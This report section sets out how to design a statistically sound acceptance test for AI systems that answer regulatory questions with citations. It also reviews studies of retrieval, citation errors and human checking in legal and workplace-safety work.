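Suppose a buyer would accept a system in which 5% of citations are false and wants to reject one in which 10% are. The buyer also wants at most a 5% chance of accepting the bad system and at most about a 20% chance of rejecting the good one. The usual approximation for the number of citations to check is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.10 × 0.90) + 0.842 × √(0.05 × 0.95)) / (0.10 − 0.05)]² ≈ 184

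The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to risks of 5% and 20%. Rounding the sample up to 200 citations gives the rule that a system is accepted if at most 12 are false. By the exact binomial calculation, a system passes 3% of the time if its true rate of false citations is 10%, and 80% of the time if the rate is 5%.

The rule is unreliable with 50 citations, because a limit of two false citations would accept the bad system 11% of the time and reject the good one 46% of the time.

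The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but errors in the same answer are not. If the system misreads the platform, it may get every citation wrong. The tester should therefore pick one citation at random from each answer, which requires 200 answerable questions. Telling two systems apart at these rates takes about 435 questions each if they answer different questions, and usually fewer if they answer the same ones.

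A test set needs enough examples of each kind of question. Wang and colleagues had only 13 partly answerable questions, and the plausible range for DeepKnown's lead on them was 8 to 31 points. With 50 unanswerable questions, a measured refusal rate of 80% is uncertain by about 11 points either way.

### The acceptance test

A reasonable test has 250 questions. Of these, 200 are answerable from the collection, including at least 50 on exceptions and 50 on amended rules, and the other 50 are unanswerable or only partly answerable. The system's model answers the questions under several conditions. This mix is harder than ordinary use, so the tester should report the results for each group separately.

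| Run | What the model receives | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | The clauses it retrieves itself | What users will get |
| No retrieval | The question alone | How much of the score comes from memory or vague wording |
| Correct clauses supplied | The experts' required clauses | Errors that remain when the search is perfect |
| One clause withheld | The required clauses minus one | Whether the system declines when evidence is missing |
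| Repeats | 50 of the questions, five times each, through the complete system | Whether the answer and its citations stay the same |

If the complete system scores about the same as the run without retrieval, the score does not measure traceability and the tester needs a different one. If the complete system scores much lower than the run with the correct clauses, the search is missing clauses, and a better writing model will not help much. If the model omits exceptions even when it has them, the problem is in the instructions or the model.

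The report should give the counts behind every percentage. It should also include the four figures for the conditions, both abstention rates, the share of correct conclusions, and the numbers of empty and uncited replies. The limit for citations that do not resolve should be zero, because a program can catch them all before release. Even if a test finds none in 200 answers, the true rate could be up to about 1.5%. The limit for missed clauses depends on the consequences. In a system for site managers, some answers that mistakenly impose a duty are tolerable, but each answer that wrongly denies one needs an explanation before anybody accepts the system.

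Whatever the totals are, a person should read every answer that missed an exception, every confident reply to an unanswerable question, and every correct conclusion that rests on the wrong clause, since it may be right by luck. The tester should also read about 30 answers that passed all the checks. For each failure, the log should show whether the clause was in the collection, whether the search found it, which filter, if any, removed it, and whether the model received it and left it out. If the crew wrongly gets a "yes", lowering the relevance threshold can help if the threshold dropped 500(a)(2)(i), but not if the model had the exception in its prompt and did not use it.

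## Whether traceable answers reduce errors in legal and safety work

A system that cites the right clauses in its acceptance test may still not reduce its users' mistakes. Retrieving the source text may reduce errors in the answers, showing the citation may remove some more, and readers may catch some of the rest by checking the sources. Few studies separate these effects. Researchers have repeatedly measured the effect of retrieval but hardly ever that of citations alone, and most of what they know about checking comes from lawyers and litigants.

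### What retrieval adds to a model's memory

*Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Automated Regulatory Gap Analysis* (Mariyanayagam, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, reports a controlled experiment on 93 information-security risks. Each risk described a weakness in an organization, and two thirds of the records also listed what the organization had done about it. The model had to name the control that applied in ISO/IEC 27002, an international security standard, and the matching clause in guidance from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It then judged whether the organization's measures were enough. This gap analysis differed from question answering in that the input described a company's own controls and every risk had exactly one correct clause in each document.

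Each model worked once from memory and once with retrieval, where it had to choose among the five clauses returned by a search that combined keywords and meaning.

| Document | Model | Correct clause from memory | Correct clause with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27002 | GPT-5.1 | 43.0% | 79.6% |
| ISO/IEC 27002 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.0% | 84.9% |
| ENISA guidance | GPT-5.1 | 0% | 33.3% |
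| ENISA guidance | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 35.5% |

Retrieval nearly doubled GPT-5.1's score on the ISO controls. It changed Claude Opus 4.6's result by one risk out of 93, evidently because that model had already learned the standard in training. Without retrieval, neither model could name any ENISA clauses, probably because the agency published the guidance in June 2025, too late for their training data.

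Even with retrieval, about two thirds of the ENISA answers were wrong. For 34 risks, the search left the correct clause out of its five results. For the other 59, GPT-5.1 picked the wrong clause 28 times. The model could choose only from the search results, so most of its answers would direct an auditor to a real but incorrect clause.

The test was easier than real compliance work in one respect, because a real risk may fall under several controls. The expert who supplied the test's 93 risks apparently wrote one for each of the ISO standard's 93 controls, since both sets divide among the standard's four chapters in the same way. The experiment therefore could not show whether a model would miss some of the controls that apply to a risk. A second expert agreed almost perfectly with the scoring of 120 sampled results, but that expert only compared the model's choices with the first expert's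 list, so the agreement is weak evidence that the list was right.

The judgments about the organizations' measures are harder to interpret. GPT-5.1's accuracy rose from 78.5% to 98.9% with retrieval, but this score counted "partially covered" as correct when the right answer was "covered". For 31 risks, the organization had done everything the clause required. With retrieval, GPT-5.1 never answered "covered", and Claude did so for one risk. When only exact matches counted, GPT-5.1's accuracy rose from 59.1% to 65.6% and Claude's stayed at 62.4%. Unneeded alarms are the safer error, but compliance staff who get one for every requirement they have met will soon ignore them. One possible answer to the scaffold crew's question is also that nothing more is needed, and systems seem unlikely to give that answer.

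The models also rated their own confidence from 1 to 10. With retrieval, the number of wrong ISO choices that GPT-5.1 rated 7 or higher fell from 49 to 18, mainly because it made fewer errors. Nearly all its remaining errors were rated 7 or higher, so a reader can't use the score to decide which answers to check.

Retrieval also has to return the current text. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Meta AI and Perplexity, which searches the web for each question, on 60 Indian contract cases. The tools scored between 80% and 100% on cases about long-settled rules for forming a contract. Ten cases depended on recent law, chiefly a 2018 amendment that made courts much readier to order a party to carry out a contract. ChatGPT got seven of these right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. The researchers suspect that older judgments, which far outnumber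 newer ones, bias the models toward the old rule. A web search would probably return the same mix of old and new pages. Ten cases are too few to rank the tools, and the prompt required a definite verdict even where the law was unsettled. Still, Perplexity's result suggests that searching the open web is no substitute for a collection that records when each clause was in force.

### A safety chatbot for machine operators

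*A Multimodal Manufacturing Safety Chatbot* (Singh, Hamilton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers workplace safety questions about a milling machine, a lathe and a robot arm that works beside people. Its sources include OSHA's rules on machine guarding and on locking out power during maintenance, federal safety alerts, and the manufacturers' manuals. The researchers tested 24 set-ups on 60 questions about the robot. The set-ups differed in search method, number of passages retrieved, and which of two small versions of GPT-5 they used. A language model compared each answer with a reference answer that safety specialists had reviewed.

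The best set-up answered 52 of the 60 questions correctly (87%). Averaged over the other settings, accuracy ranged from 50% with the weakest search method to 77% with the two best. The larger of the two models averaged 73% and the smaller one 62%. Giving the model seven passages instead of three made almost no difference. Search quality therefore mattered more than any other setting, as it did with the ENISA guidance.

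The result doesn't show that retrieval reduced errors, because the researchers never ran the models without it. They also used the same 60 questions to choose the best of 24 set-ups and to measure its accuracy, so its true accuracy is probably somewhat lower. Eleven specialists then compared the answers of the two best set-ups on ten questions, but they were asked which answer was closer to the reference, not whether either was safe to follow.

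The chatbot links its answers to source passages, but nobody measured whether those passages supported the answers. A passage could run to about 3,000 words, so an operator checking an answer may have several pages to read. The researchers wrote the questions from the machines' manuals, and their example of a complex question asks only for the robot's external connection ports. An operator asking whether a maintenance job falls under an exception to the lockout rule would face the same difficulty as the scaffold crew, and the 86.66% result is little evidence of how the chatbot would handle that kind of question. The evaluators were engineers and researchers, but Singh and colleagues plan to study operators, including whether they accept wrong advice.

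### Legal research tools

Legal research tools that use retrieval still make errors, although companies that sell them once claimed that retrieval would nearly eliminate invented law. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three such tools, all launched between October 2023 and January 2024, on 202 questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it stated something false or cited a source that did not support it. The tools' hallucination rates ranged from 17% to 33%. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately.

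*How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an error rate of 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval. Westlaw's tool appears to have run on GPT-4, so comparing its 33% rate with that 43% is the closest the test comes to isolating the effect of retrieval. The gain is modest for a product backed by one of the best legal databases in the world. The questions were deliberately difficult. Seventy depended on a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, and 22 contained a false premise, so everyday error rates were probably lower. The products have changed since the test, so these figures are out of date.

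In compliance work, a system should check whether the duty assumed in a question really exists before it explains how to comply. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes a test by Anna Guo in which most tools accepted a question that wrongly assumed an obligation, and only specialized ones reported that there was none. "Which guardrails does the crew need at 8 feet?" is a question of this type. A search for guardrails and heights will find the 6-foot rule, and the answer will cite it.

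*VLAIR* (2025), a later independent test by the benchmarking company Vals AI, better reflects recent tools. It put 200 questions from US law firms to three legal research products, ChatGPT, and lawyers working without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%.

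The legal products and ChatGPT both averaged 80% for accuracy, but the legal products scored six points higher on the sources they cited. ChatGPT searches the web by default, so the test compares a curated legal database with the open web rather than retrieval with no retrieval. As in the VeriCite experiment, better sources did not come with more correct answers. A better source still makes an answer more useful to a reader who intends to check it.

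On the 14 questions about more than one jurisdiction, scores were 14 points lower on average, and only ChatGPT's score did not drop. Contractors with crews in several states routinely ask such questions. The test was easier than real use in this respect, because each question specified which jurisdiction to search.

The choice of products also limits what the test can show. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and the market leaders are absent, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Vals AI also has a customer relationship with at least one of the companies it tested. *Evaluating AI in Legal Operations* compares five tools, including one of the market leaders. Lexis+ AI did best, but all five hallucinated.

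### Trials with law students

Tests of a tool alone leave out the person who uses its answers. In a trial reported in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of two newer tools. Vincent AI retrieves legal sources, while o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI reasoning model, worked without retrieved sources. The trial included 127 students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. Each student did two tasks with each tool and two without AI.

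Vincent AI and o1-preview both improved the quality of students' work and raised productivity in five of the six tasks, with significant gains of 50% to 130%. In the earlier version of *AI-Powered Lawyering*, students using Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as students without AI, while students using o1-preview produced more.

The trial suggests that a tool with retrieval can help users avoid the extra errors that AI tends to introduce, but students using it did not make fewer errors than unaided students. The two tools run on different models and have different interfaces, so the students' results can't be attributed to the citations. The tasks included persuasive letters and analyses of complaints, which leave more room for judgment than identifying which clause governs a platform.

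None of these comparisons gave people the same answers with and without citations. The reliance experiments described earlier did this with general-knowledge questions, and adding sources barely reduced people's acceptance of wrong answers that came with an explanation. On this evidence, citations alone probably remove few errors, though they make errors easier to find for someone who is already looking.

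### Real sources that do not support the claim

Retrieval has made invented sources rarer, but the errors that remain are harder to spot. Magesh and colleagues call an answer misgrounded when it is correct but cites a source that does not support it or does not apply. They consider misleading citations of real sources potentially more dangerous than invented ones, because a reader has to open the source, understand it, judge its authority and compare it with the claim. A reader can detect an invented case in seconds, because a search for it finds nothing.

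Cheong and colleagues interviewed 16 current or former US public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, and an investigator in a defenders' office. One interviewee described asking the AI tools of Westlaw and LexisNexis whether Missouri courts recognize temporary insanity. The answer might report that the courts are split and cite a case that sets out conditions, but when you read it, "the case does not say what the AI assistant said it says." Another interviewee asked about the standard for ordering a mistrial because of conduct after the trial. The tool returned a case in which the defendant's first trial had ended in a mistrial, but the decision was about a later trial. That case was the same kind of distractor as 501(b)(1).

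Nine of the 17 called AI output unhelpful or unreliable for their work. These are recollections from volunteers, most of whom had not used AI professionally, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. In each case, though, experienced readers found the errors by reading the cited decision.

A reader who checks the cited source can still be misled by outdated law. Magesh and colleagues describe an answer from Lexis+ AI about the legal test for abortion restrictions. It cited a real case that no court had overturned, but relied on that case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A reader who opened the cited case would have found the outdated test there. The same thing can happen with a regulation when the system cites an old interpretation letter that quotes a superseded threshold. The letter exists and supports the claim, but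 the rule is no longer in force. Checking only the letter's date would miss this. The record also has to link the letter to the clause it explains, so that an amendment to the clause marks the letter for review.

Automatic checkers have the same weakness as hurried readers. In *From Process to Evidence*, James Bryan Williams, who works for a New York appellate court, discusses a benchmark in which Liu's team planted errors in legal briefs. Detection systems reliably found nonexistent cases and mismatched names, but not wrong page references or misstatements of what a source says. The system that caught the most errors found 83% of them but flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones, so a lawyer using it would spend most of the time on false alarms.

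### What a review of the answer can't reveal

Williams separates errors that appear in the output from errors of omission. A reviewer can check an invented citation, a misquotation or a misstated ruling against the record, but can find a missing authority only by redoing the research that the tool was supposed to do. In Williams's view, reviewing the output therefore cannot, even in principle, discharge the duty to check for omissions.

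Removing invented citations may not reduce the number of errors that reach users if reviewers already catch them. In a hypothetical example, 100 answers contain six invented citations, four misread clauses and four missing exceptions. A careful reviewer catches all the invented citations, half the misread clauses and none of the missing exceptions, so six errors get through, four of them omissions. If software removes every invented citation before review, the reviewer has less to do and the count of visible errors (invented citations and misread clauses) falls from ten to four, but the same six errors reach users.

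Williams points out that courts already accept statistical evidence about software that sorts documents into relevant and irrelevant ones for a lawsuit. In that task, the set of documents is fixed, people can label a sample, and the legal standard is itself a rate. He argues that none of this is true of generated documents, and that a lawyer who judges one output learns nothing about the next.

A collection of regulations is a fixed set of numbered clauses. Experts can list the governing clauses for a sample of questions, so a tester can measure how often a system misses one. Listing the linked exceptions beside each cited clause also makes some omissions visible, but it can't reveal a clause that nobody linked or a document that nobody added to the collection. If a system misses a governing clause in 5% of test answers, a manager can't tell from that rate whether today's answer has the same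 fault. When lives depend on the answer, someone who knows the rules still has to look for the governing clause without starting from the system's answer.

### Duties to check

Professional rules make lawyers responsible for checking the tools they use. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), as Williams describes it, lawyers must understand what a tool can and can't do and verify its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. They may check less if earlier testing gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

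In March 2026, New York's court system adopted 22 NYCRR Part 161, effective June 1. It allows AI in court filings and offers a model rule that individual judges may adopt. Where a judge has adopted the model rule, lawyers and people representing themselves must carefully review AI-assisted filings and make sure they contain no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. Their signature certifies the review, and they may be sanctioned if it was inadequate.

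The explicit ban on fabrication covers only the easiest condition, that a citation leads to something real. Careful review can also catch misread sources, but for the reasons above it can't catch what the filing leaves out. More broadly, Williams complains that courts and bar associations prescribe training, policies and review because nobody has the error rates a lawyer would need to judge how much review is enough. Trying a tool on short summaries teaches a lawyer little about how it handles long records, and a vendor may change the model behind a product without changing the product's name. Official approval can also mislead. When New York's court technology division approves a tool for court staff, it confirms that the tool is technologically safe to use, not that it suits a particular task.

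The acceptance test described earlier would supply some of the missing evidence. If it shows that a system rarely misstates thresholds but often overlooks transitional dates, a compliance officer can focus on checking dates. The results apply only to the system version and document collection tested, so the buyer has to rerun at least part of the test after each update.

Checking also takes time. Williams cites what other researchers call the verification-value paradox, in which verifying AI output takes up the time that AI saves. Printing the clause beside the claim makes visible errors quicker to check, but omissions take as long as before because the reviewer has to repeat the search.

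Court incidents show how uneven the checking has been. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made the problem famous, lawyers were punished for citations that failed to resolve because the cases did not exist. The invented material in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a federal case in Mississippi, also failed to resolve. By Williams's account, the law firm had a written policy requiring independent verification, and a lawyer filed the documents anyway. The court ordered the lawyer to take training courses on AI. Williams cites *Landberg v. City of New York*, a 2026 appellate decision, as an example of a misstated ruling, which fails the condition of support. A New York judge has complained of omission, in AI-generated filings that ignore controlling decisions of the state's appellate courts. One database has logged more than 2,290 incidents, but such counts consist mostly of inventions,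 which opponents and clerks can discover by looking up a case, and seldom include filings that left out a governing rule.

### People without a lawyer or a safety officer

Many people who ask about rules have no professional duty to check the answers and little training in how to do so. Of the 1,345 incidents of fabricated citations that Cheong and colleagues reported as of April 2026, 803 involved people representing themselves. Their use of AI is growing. In a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints that Williams cites, the share of text that a detector flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026, although such detectors make mistakes.

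Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, studied 153 accounts that people posted on Reddit about using AI for a real legal problem. A minority said they had verified the advice, for example by asking several models, and some posted it for other users to criticize before acting. Most did not mention verification. Some of these writers may have checked without saying so, and people who post about their legal problems are not typical of everyone who has one. The researchers conclude that people act on the advice because it sounds like a lawyer and reassures them.

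Asking a second model is a weak way to check an answer about regulations. All three tools in the Indian contract test did worse on recently changed law, so two of them can easily both give the old rule. Reading the clause on an official website is a better check, and a small contractor can do it in a minute if the answer gives the exact paragraph.

People may learn to check citations after encountering fabricated ones. In a survey of 380 Indian law students, also by John and colleagues, those who had encountered fabricated citations several times rated their habit of verifying at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had encountered none. The causation could also run the other way, because students who verify more will discover more fabrications. About 71% had received no formal training on the ethical use of AI, although 82% knew that submitting invented cases could lead to contempt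 proceedings.

Several of the defenders who teach feared that students who depend on AI would never learn to research and judge for themselves. A second randomized trial, with about 100 law students according to the blog Midwest Frontier AI, had more hopeful results. Students who used AI early, while gathering the legal materials, later did better without it, Schwarcz says in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*. The interview also covers the risks of using AI to revise an analysis. A site manager is unlikely to get the practice these students had, so the system has to make each check small enough for an untrained person to do.
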